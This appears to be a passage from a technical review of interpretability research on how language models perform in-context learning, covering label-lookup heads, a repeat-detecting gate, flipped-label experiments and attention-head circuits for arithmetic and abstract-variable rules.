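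About ninety heads in the upper layers read the label tokens. Each works like an induction head that matches on the class of a sentence instead of on a token. Ablating twenty of them raised the loss by 0.74 nats, as described in the first section.

A reader's softmax also includes the first position of the prompt, which serves as an attention sink, a place where heads put attention they don't spend elsewhere. Suppose that a prompt has $N$ slots, of which $n$ match the query. Set the score of a non-matching slot to 0, and let $L$ be the score of a matching slot and $S$ the score of the sink. If all remaining positions together contribute $r$ to the softmax, the share of attention on the matching slots is

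$$m=\frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L}+(N-n)+r+e^{S}}$$

This follows directly from the softmax, but whether one set of constants per head describes the head's behaviour across prompts is an empirical question. Gao and Gao fitted the constants on twelve-demonstration prompts with two, three, four or six classes. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and for 124 of 125 in Llama. This is weak evidence, because the fit has two free quantities per head ($r$ and $e^S$ appear only as a sum) and covers only four conditions. A better test used prompts with one slot per class, which were not used in the fit. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen3-4B and 0.04 in Llama.

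The formula failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations. Gao and Gao had set a median error below 0.07 as the criterion, but the median errors were 0.15 and 0.13. The formula nearly always predicted too much attention on the matching slots. Each head's total attention to these slots seems to be roughly fixed. For one head, the total was 0.18 with six matching slots and 0.19 with nine, so adding demonstrations spread about the same attention over more slots. Nobody has explained why the total is fixed.

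### A signal that opens the lookup

Most text contains no demonstrations, so a model that always copied labels would usually be wrong. In Qwen3-4B, the lookup depends on whether labels repeat in the prompt. The model gives the right label 60 to 80% of the time with two demonstrations per class but only about 20% of the time with one, partly because it then often answers with something other than a label. It can still retrieve a label that appears only once if other labels in the prompt appear twice.

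Gao and Gao compared prompts that were identical except for whether their labels repeated. At the final arrow, a single direction in the residual stream, which they call the gate, perfectly separated the two kinds of held-out prompts. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 attend from a label token to earlier copies of the same label, and later heads average their signal over the label tokens and pass it to the arrow. Ablating the sixteen heads moved the gate signal about halfway from its value for repeated labels to its value for unique ones, and the source of the other half is unknown. Ablating random heads barely changed the signal.

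The gate mostly acts on the sink. Gao and Gao added the gate's direction, at the strength the model uses, to prompts with unique labels. In three strong readers, the sink's score fell by 1.75, 3.25 and 3.65 nats relative to a matching slot, while the gap between matching and non-matching slots grew by less than 0.5 nats.

As an example of such a shift, take the foo/bar prompt with $N=4$, $n=2$, $L=2$ and $r=1$, and suppose that opening the gate lowers the sink's score from 5 to 1.75 and changes nothing else. The sink contributes $e^5\approx148.4$ when the gate is closed and $e^{1.75}\approx5.8$ when it is open, while the matching slots contribute $2e^2\approx14.8$ either way.

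| Share of attention | Gate closed | Gate open |
|---|---|---|
| Matching slots ("bar") | 0.089 | 0.628 |
| Non-matching slots ("foo") | 0.012 | 0.085 |
| Sink | 0.893 | 0.245 |
| Everything else | 0.006 | 0.042 |

The matching slots receive about 7.4 times as much attention as the others in both columns. Opening the gate leaves that ratio unchanged but makes the reader copy about seven times as much. The constants are invented, but real heads show a similar contrast. One reader put 0.91 of its attention on the sink when all four labels differed and 0.21 when each of two labels appeared twice.

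The gate's effect on the answer depends less on the readers' queries than this calculation suggests. With the sixteen repeat-detecting heads ablated, Gao and Gao added the gate direction to prompts with unique labels, which raised the margin by 0.58 nats. When they also removed the direction from the query inputs of twenty readers, the margin still rose by 0.43 nats. With the direction added at double strength, the same removal reduced the rise from 0.90 to 0.61 nats. So only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect passes through those queries, and they could not find a specific second route for the rest.

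### Heads that push against the latest label

Another 24 heads in Qwen3-4B, which Gao and Gao call brakes, write against the label that appeared most recently. Ablating all of them on a fresh set of prompts roughly tripled the margin, raising it by 1.39 nats (95% interval 0.88 to 1.88). Ablating 24 random heads raised it by 0.22 nats.

Gao and Gao argue that the heads that weaken correct answers offset a bias in the readers, whose scores favour the last slot over the first by 0.5 to 0.85 nats. Without these heads, Qwen3-4B favours whichever label came last. In the foo/bar prompt the last label is "foo", so the bias works against the right answer. Cho and colleagues had already observed a likely cause of such a bias in Llama 3. The model encodes texts more similarly when they are close together in the prompt, so its encodings of the demonstrations nearest the query are more like that of the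 query.

The brakes correct this only on average, since the order of the demonstrations still matters a lot on individual prompts. The origin of the brakes is also unclear. Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning on prompts with many demonstrations to strengthen them, because recency does more harm in such prompts. But ablating the brakes had about the same effect after this training (+1.32 nats) as after training on prompts with few demonstrations (+1.44).

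### Why the model uses so many heads

The attention of a single reader head already distinguishes the classes, though weakly. Gao and Gao argue that the head's limitation is the strength of its output. No head in Qwen3-4B directly contributes more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. A change of 1.3 nats between two prompts needs at least four, because one head's contribution can change from +0.2 to −0.2. In practice, 14 heads account for half of such a change and 46 account for 80%.

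Most of these last writers are not readers. Heads in the final six layers directly contribute 0.66 nats of an average margin of 0.68, while the layers where most readers are found contribute only 0.14 (the two sum to more than the margin because late MLPs subtract some). The readers matter because later layers use what they collect. Gao and Gao changed a demonstration's class and patched in only the outputs of twenty readers, which reproduced 60% of the effect on the answer. About two thirds of that 60% passed through the attention heads and MLPs of the last six layers, and the rest went straight to the logits.

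The argument from output strength gives a minimum of seven heads, far fewer than ninety, and it assumes the limit of 0.2 nats without explaining it. Attention heads in general don't have such a low limit, since one or two readers were enough for margins near 10 nats in a small transformer that Gao and Gao trained. They also tested whether strengthening three readers could make up for removing the other seventeen. Ablating the seventeen caused a loss of 0.89 nats. Multiplying the outputs of the remaining three by four reduced that loss only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying them by eight made it worse. The seventeen readers evidently supply something besides strength that the three lack.

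### Keeping only the named heads

If the account is complete, the model should still work with only the named heads running at the final arrow. The first section introduced a test of this with 67 heads, and Gao and Gao repeated it with larger sets, using outputs from matched prompts as replacements and leaving the late MLPs running. One search added twelve heads, and a later one, on prompts whose labels are meaningful words, added 110 more. The table gives the resulting margins, calculated from the reported changes:

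| Heads kept at the arrow | Labels like "zorp" | Labels like "foo" |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 79 named heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| A random set of about that size | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| 189 named heads | 2.40 | 1.44 |

They summarise the result for 79 heads as about 60% of the margin. In this version of the test, the figure is 59% for one kind of label and 49% for the other.

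The 189 heads are clearly sufficient, but on their own they more than double the full model's margin for both kinds of label. The remaining heads must therefore reduce the margin on balance, and a full description of the model's behaviour would have to include them. The test leaves every other position untouched, so all heads still run at the label tokens, and it checks only whether the named heads can read the slots. Gao and Gao did not look for the smallest sufficient set, so some of the 189 may be unnecessary.

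### Building the circuit

To test whether the described parts can do the job, Gao and Gao set the weights of a three-layer transformer by hand. The first layer writes the classes and flags repeated labels, the second averages the flags into a gate, and the third contains the readers. With repeated labels, the readers put 0.02 of their attention on the sink and the margin was 0.83 nats. Disabling the repeat detector raised the sink's share to 0.54 and lowered the margin to 0.39, and adding the gate signal back restored it. Because Gao and Gao built the mechanism in, this shows only that the parts are sufficient when wired this way.

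To test whether training would produce the same parts, they trained a four-layer model with 3.4 million parameters on artificial sentences. Each sentence had three words that shared exactly one of eight hidden classes, and the labels changed with every prompt. The model learned the task abruptly. It stored classes at the label tokens and read them with one or two heads in the last layer, but it had no gate and did equally well whether or not labels repeated.

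In that training data, looking up a label always helped, so a gate had no benefit. Gao and Gao therefore made the right answer unpredictable whenever no label repeated. The model learned this version in four of five training runs, and in all four it looked up labels confidently only when some label had repeated. The margins were about 9 nats with repeated labels and 2 with unique ones. In three of the four runs, pushing the internal state along the gate direction moved the answer at least three nats further than a random push. This supports their explanation that pretrained models develop a gate because copying labels is often a mistake in ordinary text, though nobody has tested it by changing a language model's pretraining data.

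Released pretraining checkpoints of the OLMo-2 models give a rough idea of when the parts appear. Both the 1-billion and the 7-billion-parameter model already copied repeated labels at their earliest checkpoints. The smaller model began to withhold labels when none repeated somewhere between 315 and 839 billion tokens. Looking up labels by class came last, appearing by 630 billion tokens in the larger model and never in the smaller one. Gao and Gao read this as a fixed order of copying, then withholding, then looking up by class. The larger model was already withholding labels at its first checkpoint, so neither model shows the whole sequence. Each measurement also used only thirty prompts.

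### Differences between models and range of the account

All three pretrained models keep the label's identity and the sentence's class at the label tokens, but they differ in what happens afterwards:

| | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a demonstration's class change carried by twenty readers | 60% | all | 45% |
| Share of the readers' effect that passes through late layers | about two thirds | about two thirds | none detected |
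| Heads that compute the query's class | two carry 40% | many | many |

The percentages are for labels like "zorp".

The gate also varies between models. Llama still answers with a label on 67% of prompts whose labels are all different, compared with 10% for Qwen3-4B. Ablating the repeat-detecting heads shifted the gate signal in the expected direction in all three models, but changed the answers as predicted only in Qwen3-4B. In Llama, ablating the sixteen heads with the highest induction scores raised the margin by about a nat, because those heads keep the readers' attention on the sink. Heads with high induction scores can therefore suppress a lookup as well as perform one.

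In Llama, ablating any single head changed the margin by at most 0.12 nats. Ablating the 24 strongest brakes together raised it by 1.90 nats, and ablating the 20 strongest readers together lowered it by 0.56 nats, while ablating random sets of heads had little effect. A search for individually important heads would have missed both groups.

Gao and Gao's main account covers short sentences with two possible labels and at most twelve demonstrations. They also report extensions to meaningful labels, other model sizes and an instruction-tuned model. Gur-Arieh et al. (2026) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that nine models combined three retrieval mechanisms when prompts linked many entities to one another, so a single lookup by class may not be enough for such prompts.

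Gao and Gao's paper is a preprint, and no independent group appears to have replicated it. Cho and colleagues' peer-reviewed work supports the general outline but not the gate or the brakes. The two-stage circuit that Bakalova and colleagues traced in Gemma-2 2B has a similar structure, but their tasks didn't require the model to choose among the demonstrations by class.

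## When the examples contradict prior knowledge or one another

Most few-shot prompts use meaningful labels such as "positive" and "negative" rather than "foo" and "bar". A model can then reach the right answer from the meaning of the labels, from how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels, or from both. Researchers separate these influences by putting wrong labels in the demonstrations.

### Random labels and flipped labels

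In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave each demonstration a label drawn at random from the task's labels. They tested six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, on as many as 26 datasets, usually with 16 demonstrations. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Other changes often lowered scores more. For example, replacing the demonstrations' inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

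Random labels are a weak test of whether a model follows the pairing of inputs and labels in its examples. In a task with two labels, about half of the random labels are correct, and the wrong ones don't form a consistent alternative. Flipping the labels provides a consistent alternative because every label is wrong in the same way.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels in six binary classification tasks, with 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that follows flipped demonstrations should score below 50%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% when all were flipped. Small models changed little and mostly stayed above 50%. Even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 behaved like a small model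 in this test, dropping only to about the level of guessing.

Pan and colleagues compared random labels with meaningless ones on 16 datasets. With random labels, accuracy was roughly flat across model sizes and numbers of demonstrations. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters was about 10 points above chance with eight demonstrations. When the labels were numbers, reassigned for every prompt, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT-66B did as well with numbers as with correct ordinary labels. These results suggest that task recognition works at any size and that task learning needs a large model.

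Later results make the size threshold look less firm. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models tested learned flipped labels on tasks about understanding a given text. The models included Mamba2-1.3B, a state-space model, which carries forward a running summary of the text instead of attending back to it.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion from eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The main evidence, a "semantic override rate" of zero, is uninformative because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do. The other figures are more useful. With eight flipped demonstrations, 52.6% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers on a film-review dataset matched the flipped label. Accuracy on sentiment tasks dropped by 5 to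 10 points with one demonstration and by more than 40 with eight, so eight may have been too few to override the labels' usual meanings. The prompts also told the model to classify sentiment, which probably reinforced those meanings.

More demonstrations seem to help. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned flipped labels for financial sentiment, but it needed substantially more demonstrations than to adopt a persona. Some flips remain hard to learn in context. When *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" in a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the start, in-context learning alone did very badly, while fine-tuned models did much better.

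### Splitting the margin in two

Gao and Gao measured how strongly each influence acts. They wrote every prompt twice, once with natural labels and once with the two labels exchanged. Suppose that the labels are "animal" and "food" and the query is about a dog. In the natural prompt, the demonstrations and the meaning of the words both favour "animal". In the flipped prompt, the demonstrations favour "food" while the meaning still favours "animal". If the correct label is always the one the demonstrations imply, and if $R$ is the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations and $P$ the part that follows word meaning, then

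$$M_{\text{natural}}=R+P,\qquad M_{\text{flipped}}=R-P$$

and therefore

$$R=\tfrac12(M_{\text{natural}}+M_{\text{flipped}}),\qquad P=\tfrac12(M_{\text{natural}}-M_{\text{flipped}})$$

For Qwen3-4B, the average margins over 96 such pairs were 5.40 and 0.35 nats. A pair with these margins has $R=(5.40+0.35)/2\approx2.87$ and $P=(5.40-0.35)/2\approx2.52$. In the natural prompt, $R$ and $P$ add up and make "animal" more than 200 times as likely as "food". In the flipped prompt, they nearly cancel, and "food" is only about 1.4 times as likely as "animal".

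The split also explains how a model can tolerate random labels and still follow flipped ones. Suppose every demonstration has equal influence and a fraction $f$ have the wrong label. The margin in favour of the true label is then roughly $P+(1-2f)R$. With random labels, $f$ is about one half, so the demonstrations cancel one another and $P$ alone is enough to give the right answer. With all labels flipped, the margin is $P-R$, and the answer changes only if $R$ is larger than $P$. This is only an approximation, because real demonstrations don't have equal influence.

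Calculating a half-sum and a half-difference is not evidence of two mechanisms, because any two numbers have both. Ablations provide better evidence. Removing the MLPs outside a named late group reduced performance by 3.8 nats with natural labels but only 1.1 nats with labels like "foo", which suggests that word meaning depends much more on those MLPs.

The two parts aren't entirely separate, however. With "foo" and "bar", where only the demonstrations can help, Qwen3-4B's margin was 1.62 nats, well below the $R$ of 2.87. Gao and Gao found that when the label is a familiar word, more of the heads that read the label tokens contribute. $P$ may also include some help from the demonstrations, which show that the task is to sort sentences into animals and food. Measuring the margin without demonstrations would help separate this help from the model's initial preference.

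### The same split at four model sizes

Gao and Gao repeated the measurement in four Qwen3 base models. All values except the ratio are in nats.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, natural labels | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin, flipped labels | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.35 | +1.05 |
| $R$ (follows demonstrations) | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| $P$ (follows word meaning) | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
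| $P/R$ | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Margin, labels like "foo" | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 2.43 |

In the smallest model, the flipped demonstrations contribute about one nat, just enough to cancel the effect of the words' meaning. Both $R$ and $P$ grow with model size, but $R$ grows faster. Accuracy can change abruptly when $R$ overtakes $P$, even if both grow smoothly, so an ability that seems to appear suddenly in large models needn't depend on a new component. Consistent with this, the readers, brakes and gate from the previous section were all present at 0.6 billion parameters.

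Model size can't be the only factor, because Qwen3-8B favours the flipped label on average, while the far larger GPT-3 didn't in Wei and colleagues' tests. The tasks were different, but training presumably matters too.

Gao and Gao also propose a more specific cause. They looked for heads whose removal raises $P$, which they call brakes on word meaning, and added up the effects of removing them one at a time. The total rose along with the flipped-label margin, from 1.7 nats in the smallest model to 2.1, 3.6 and 4.0 in the other three. But the readers' total effect also rose with each increase in model size, from 2.1 to 5.9 nats, and four models are too few to tell which increase matters. The census covered 288 heads in each of the two smaller models and 640 in each of the two larger ones, which may explain part of the jump between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A more direct test would be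 to remove these brakes together and check whether the larger models stop following flipped labels.

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a rival explanation based on a theoretical analysis. Smaller models concentrate on the most important hidden features, while larger ones cover more features, so noise affects them more. That could explain why wrong labels hurt larger models' performance more. But sensitivity to noise alone doesn't explain why larger models also do better with consistent "foo" and "bar" labels, which contain no noise.

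Gao and Gao wrote down their predictions before they ran the census, and several failed:

- They expected a negative flipped-label margin at 1.7 billion parameters. It was +0.14, with an interval that includes zero.
- They expected the smallest model's margin with rare made-up labels to be below 0.3 nats, and it was 0.62.
- They expected the brakes' total effect on the margin to grow at every step, but it fell from 3.8 nats at 4 billion to 3.3 at 8 billion.
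- They expected the gate signal, added at its normal strength, to raise the margin clearly at every size. At 4 billion the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

The predicted rise of the flipped-label margin with size did occur.

### After instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with their instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM. Tuning improved accuracy with arbitrary labels like "foo", by 9.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, but it made the models worse at following flipped labels. When all the labels were flipped, a model that followed them would score below guessing, because accuracy was measured against the correct labels. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model dropped clearly below guessing.

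Gao and Gao found a different pattern in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. Both $P$ and $R$ grew about two and a half times, to 6.75 and 7.30 nats, although they had predicted that $P$ would rise and $R$ would stay the same. The ratio $P/R$ barely changed, from 0.88 to 0.92. The flipped-label margin comes to 0.55 nats, so on this measure the tuned model was no worse than the base model at following flipped labels. The two models had different kinds of further training, which may explain the disagreement.

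Gao and Gao conclude that post-training kept the circuit and strengthened the suppression of $P$. The first claim has fairly good support, since the 189 heads they had identified in the base model kept 79% of $R$ on their own in the tuned model, while a random set kept none. The second is more doubtful. Removing the unnamed heads in layers 16 to 27 raised $P$ by 4.9 nats, compared with about 2 in the base model, but $R$ and $P$ themselves grew by the same factor. If tuning had scaled up all the logits, all three numbers would have increased together and the model would still choose the same labels.

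### Heads that copy false labels

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) traced the influence of wrong labels through the model's layers. The prompts consistently gave each class another class's label. The paper used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after an intermediate layer into token probabilities, skipping the remaining layers.

In GPT-J, accuracy with correct and incorrect demonstrations was similar through about the first half of the 28 layers and then diverged. With incorrect demonstrations, the full model averaged 37.4% accuracy over 14 datasets, but zeroing everything after layer 16 raised this to 47.7%. Zeroing only the attention heads in those late layers had nearly the same effect (47.6%), while zeroing only the MLPs had almost none (38.0%). In the larger GPT-NeoX, removing late layers raised accuracy by less than a percentage point.

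Halawi and colleagues used a toy task to find the heads responsible, in which the model labels objects as plants, sports or animals. They scored each head by how much more it attends to labels following objects of the query's class than to other labels. Zeroing the top five of GPT-J's 448 heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect demonstrations, averaged over the 14 datasets. When only half the labels were wrong, it closed 15%. Accuracy with correct demonstrations hardly changed. On average, the five heads also raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's, while random sets of five heads showed almost no difference.

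These false induction heads, as Halawi and colleagues call them, are probably not specific to false labels. Like Gao and Gao's readers, they match on class and copy the label, so they should copy the right label when the demonstrations are correct. Removing them in that case does little harm, presumably because word meaning still supports the right answer. A control with film reviews suggests that the correct answers in the middle of the model depend on what the labels mean. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" and kept the demonstrations incorrect, intermediate layers no longer gave the original answer more often than chance.

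### One wrong example among several

Demonstrations can also contradict one another when prior knowledge favours neither side. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) studies this with two tasks that models can't do reliably without demonstrations. The first shows equations such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and asks for "6 ? 3", where the question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication. The second pairs made-up words with colours and objects. In each prompt, one demonstration follows a different rule from the rest.

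This single wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average across four models, and by as much as 58 points on the arithmetic task. Accuracy still fell when the other seven demonstrations were correct. Of the Qwen3-4B answers it changed from right to wrong, 81% used the wrong demonstration's operation, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the model had chosen at random between the two incorrect operations.

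The effect also depended on where the wrong demonstration was. In a simple weighted vote among eight demonstrations, one dissenter can win only if it has more than half of the total weight, so uneven attention is a plausible cause. Jiao and colleagues looked for two kinds of head:

- *Vulnerability heads* attend strongly to particular demonstrations, and their output changes a lot when those demonstrations are wrong. They are mostly in early and middle layers.
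- *Susceptible heads* reduce their support for the correct rule over the wrong one when a wrong demonstration is present. They are mostly in late layers.

The table shows how much accuracy on the arithmetic task changed when the researchers removed eight heads from models given one wrong demonstration. These are relative changes, so a rise from 50% to 55% would count as 10%.

| Model | Vulnerability heads | Susceptible heads | Random heads |
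|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +4.9% | +8.4% | −2.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.9% | +1.9% | −2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +11.1% | +4.3% | −2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.6% | +2.0% | −2.6% |

Only two of the 24 combinations of model, head type and number of heads showed the improvement of "over 10%" reported in the paper's abstract. In Qwen3-4B, the improvement never reached 2%. The heads contribute to the errors but may account for only a small part of them. Jiao and colleagues selected the heads by their activity at a single position in the prompt, but the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so some errors may arise later, in the written reasoning.

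### Whether demonstrations teach a mapping or select a known one

When the labels have their usual meanings, the model can perform well by selecting a task it already knows, which is why random labels often hurt performance so little. With arbitrary labels like "foo" and "bar", the model has to learn from the prompt which inputs go with each label.

Flipped labels are weaker evidence of learning, because a model could work out the usual answer and then reverse it by selecting a general "opposite" rule. Gao and Gao's results make this less likely in their setting, since the same kinds of reader head carry $R$ with natural labels and the answer with arbitrary ones. But Pan and colleagues caution that task learning may be an advanced form of task recognition, if the model relates the patterns in the demonstrations to concepts from pretraining.

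Jiao and colleagues' results on two tasks suggest that selecting a known task and learning a new one share some mechanisms. In the arithmetic task, the model only has to identify which of three familiar operations the demonstrations use, whereas the made-up words require it to learn a new mapping. Yet in Qwen3-4B, 10 of the 20 most susceptible heads were the same in both tasks. Removing the ten heads that were most susceptible in the word task also improved performance on the arithmetic task, by an average of 3.8% across the models.

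## Inferring rules over numbers and abstract variables

Some prompts require a model to infer a rule from the demonstrations and apply it to new numbers. For example, a prompt might give "1+1=3" and "2+2=5" and then ask for "3+3=", where the expected answer is 7. The model can't copy the answer from an earlier label, as it can when labelling sentences, because 7 doesn't appear in the prompt. Nor can it recall a stored fact, as it can when naming capitals once it knows which relation to apply, because what it learned about addition in pretraining favours 6.

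### Adding an unknown constant

In the prompts that Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, gave to language models, every output is the input plus an unknown constant $k$. In this example $k$ is 7 and the answer is 58:

```
12→19#40→47#5→12#63→70#28→35#51→
```

The inputs ranged from 1 to 100 and $k$ from 1 to 30. A model cannot infer $k$ from the query alone, whereas it can guess from a country's name that the answer may be a capital. With five demonstrations, Llama-3-8B-instruct answered 87% of queries correctly.

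To find the heads that carry $k$, Hu and colleagues gave each of the model's 1,024 heads a coefficient between 0 and 1. They trained the coefficients together so that the weighted sum of the heads' average outputs would make the model add $k$ without demonstrations, with a penalty that pushed most coefficients to zero. This left 33 heads, and adding their outputs gave 85% accuracy. The top 33 heads by Todd and colleagues' score, which tests one head at a time, gave 31%.

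Most of the 33 heads seem to carry general information, such as that the answer should be a number. Hu and colleagues replaced heads' average outputs for each value of $k$ with their averages over all values. The model reached 79% accuracy when only three heads, two in layer 15 and one in layer 13, kept their $k$-specific outputs. Mean-ablating these three in ordinary five-shot prompts lowered accuracy from 87% to 43%, while doing the same to random sets of three others from the 33 left it at 86% or higher for 19 of 20 sets. That accuracy fell no further than 43% suggests that $k$ also reaches the answer by other routes.

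Each of the three heads represents $k$ in a small part of its output space. Six directions account for 97% of the variation between the 30 constants, and keeping only those directions in the heads' outputs still gives 76% accuracy. In this six-dimensional space, Hu and colleagues found directions along which the output rises and falls with $k$ like a wave, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. A wave of period 10 has the same value at 7, 17 and 27, so it can represent the units digit but not the tens. A wave of period 50 has different values at these three numbers: $\cos(2\pi k/50)$ is 0.64 at 7, −0.54 at 17 and −0.97 at 27. Removing the four directions with periods of 2, 5 and 10 caused errors in the units digit, which accounted for almost all the wrong answers. Removing only the period-2 direction did little harm, so the model doesn't seem to depend on it.

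In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe a similar code for ordinary addition. They conjecture that waves make the code robust, because representing numbers along a straight line would require extreme precision.

In the example prompt, the model subtracts before the three heads act. The state at "19" already represents 19 − 12 = 7, and the heads at the final arrow attend mostly to the five outputs and collect this difference. When the constants in a prompt conflicted, as in 12→19 followed by 40→43, each output still contributed its own difference, here 7 and 3. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with one randomly chosen prompt. They did not trace how later layers add 7 to 51.

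The five contributions also depend on one another. Hu and colleagues measured the strength of the correct signal at each output over 100 prompts, then correlated the strengths for all ten pairs of outputs. In the strongest head, the negative correlations add up to −2.01 on average and the positive ones to 0.27, a total of −1.74. The lowest possible total for five signals is −2.5, because the variance of the sum of the standardised signals is 5 plus twice that total and can't be negative. When one demonstration gives a weak signal, the others tend to give stronger ones, so their sum varies less than it would if the signals were independent. Hu and colleagues call this self-correction, which is a plausible reading, but they didn't weaken an early signal to see whether later ones compensate.

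Two smaller Llama models gave similar results, but Qwen-2.5-7B fit the pattern less well. It scored 91% with demonstrations, but its best three heads restored only 29%, and only one of them showed the waves. Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, while the Llama models have one token for each number below 100. Hu and colleagues suspect that this explains Qwen's weaker fit. If so, the wave code depends partly on how a model splits up numbers.

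### Correcting a sum by one

The off-by-one task at the start of this section is harder in one respect, because the model has to compute a sum before applying the rule. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) tested six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all learned the task to some extent. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight demonstrations, even though no demonstration had the same answer as the query.

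Ye and colleagues traced the computation in Gemma-2 9B by path patching, a form of activation patching in which the replacement affects only one chosen component further on, such as a particular head's values. They took the replacements from the same prompts with ordinary sums. For "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", their proposed circuit works as follows:

1. At the first "=", early layers prepare the ordinary answer, 2. The next token is 3 instead. *Previous-token heads* at the 3 attend back to the "=" and register the discrepancy. The same happens at the 5, where the model expected 4.
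2. At the final "=", the model has prepared 6. *Function induction heads* attend to the earlier answers, 3 and 5, and bring back "+1".
3. *Consolidation heads* in the last two layers combine this with the prepared answer, and the model gives 7.

The patching results and attention patterns support the route, but the idea that heads register a discrepancy is an interpretation. Ye and colleagues also searched for the circuit using four demonstrations, and the model was right only 33% of the time with that many. They ran the later tests with 16 demonstrations, where accuracy was 86%.

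In those tests, the researchers replaced the outputs of the six function induction heads with outputs from prompts with ordinary sums. Off-by-one accuracy fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference. The experiment is strong evidence that the function induction heads carry the difference between the two tasks. It is weaker evidence that the model would fail without them, because the substituted outputs may themselves signal ordinary addition.

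Nine attention heads together implement the "+1" rule, each contributing only part of it. Ye and colleagues added each head's output to a prompt that only repeats numbers, such as "2=2, 3=", and recorded which digits became more or less likely. For an input $x$, one head makes $x+1$ more likely, another makes all digits above $x$ more likely, a third suppresses $x$ and a fourth suppresses $x-1$. When the demonstrations were off by two or by a negative number, the heads' outputs changed accordingly.

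The same six heads matter in other tasks that shift an answer. Replacing their outputs lowered accuracy on base-8 addition, on multiple-choice questions where every answer moves one letter along, and on Caesar ciphers, which shift letters through the alphabet. Some accuracy remained on the last two, so other heads must contribute to them.

Base-8 addition also shows a limit of the mechanism. The sum 25+16 is 41 in base 10 and 43 in base 8, so adding 2 corrects it, but 60+16 is 76 in both. The model therefore has to add 2 only when the units digits produce a carry. With 32 demonstrations, it correctly left the sum unchanged in 93% of cases without a carry, but made the right correction in only 14 to 16% of cases with one. Gemma-2 9B apparently infers a fixed shift much more easily than one that depends on a condition.

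In Llama 2 7B, the function induction heads are in the last three of the 32 layers, while Todd and colleagues' function-vector heads all come before layer 20. Ye and colleagues regard their function induction heads as a late version of the function-vector mechanism. The order of the computation may explain the difference in depth, since the model needs $k$ before it can add it to 51 but can correct a sum only after computing it.

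### Patterns of abstract variables

Some rules involve no arithmetic and no stored knowledge. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used patterns of random words in which the third item repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). This is an ABA prompt:

```
lamp^river^lamp
coin^glove^coin
tiger^sand^
```

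The answer, "tiger", does appear in the prompt, but a literal induction head can't find it, because no earlier "sand" exists for it to match. Llama3-70B got 95% of these prompts right with two demonstrations. Yang and colleagues propose three stages:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, work at the third item of each demonstration. At the second "lamp", they attend to the first "lamp" because the tokens match, but they copy its position in the demonstration rather than its identity. The state there now represents something like "same as the first item", which amounts to the variable A.
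2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, work at the final separator. They attend to the third items of the demonstrations and bring back the variable, here A.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the item that has the role A in the current line and copy its token, "tiger".

To distinguish heads that carry an abstract variable from heads that carry a token, Yang and colleagues patched between the ABA prompt above and an ABB prompt made of the same words: "river lamp lamp", "glove coin coin", "sand tiger". The answer to both is "tiger". If a head at the final separator carries the token "tiger", patching its output from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should leave the answer unchanged. If it carries the role "same as the second item", the answer should become "sand", which is wrong for both original prompts. Patching had this effect at the third items in early layers and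 at the final separator in middle layers. Using a second pair of prompts with the same rule but different answers, they located the heads that carry the token in later layers.

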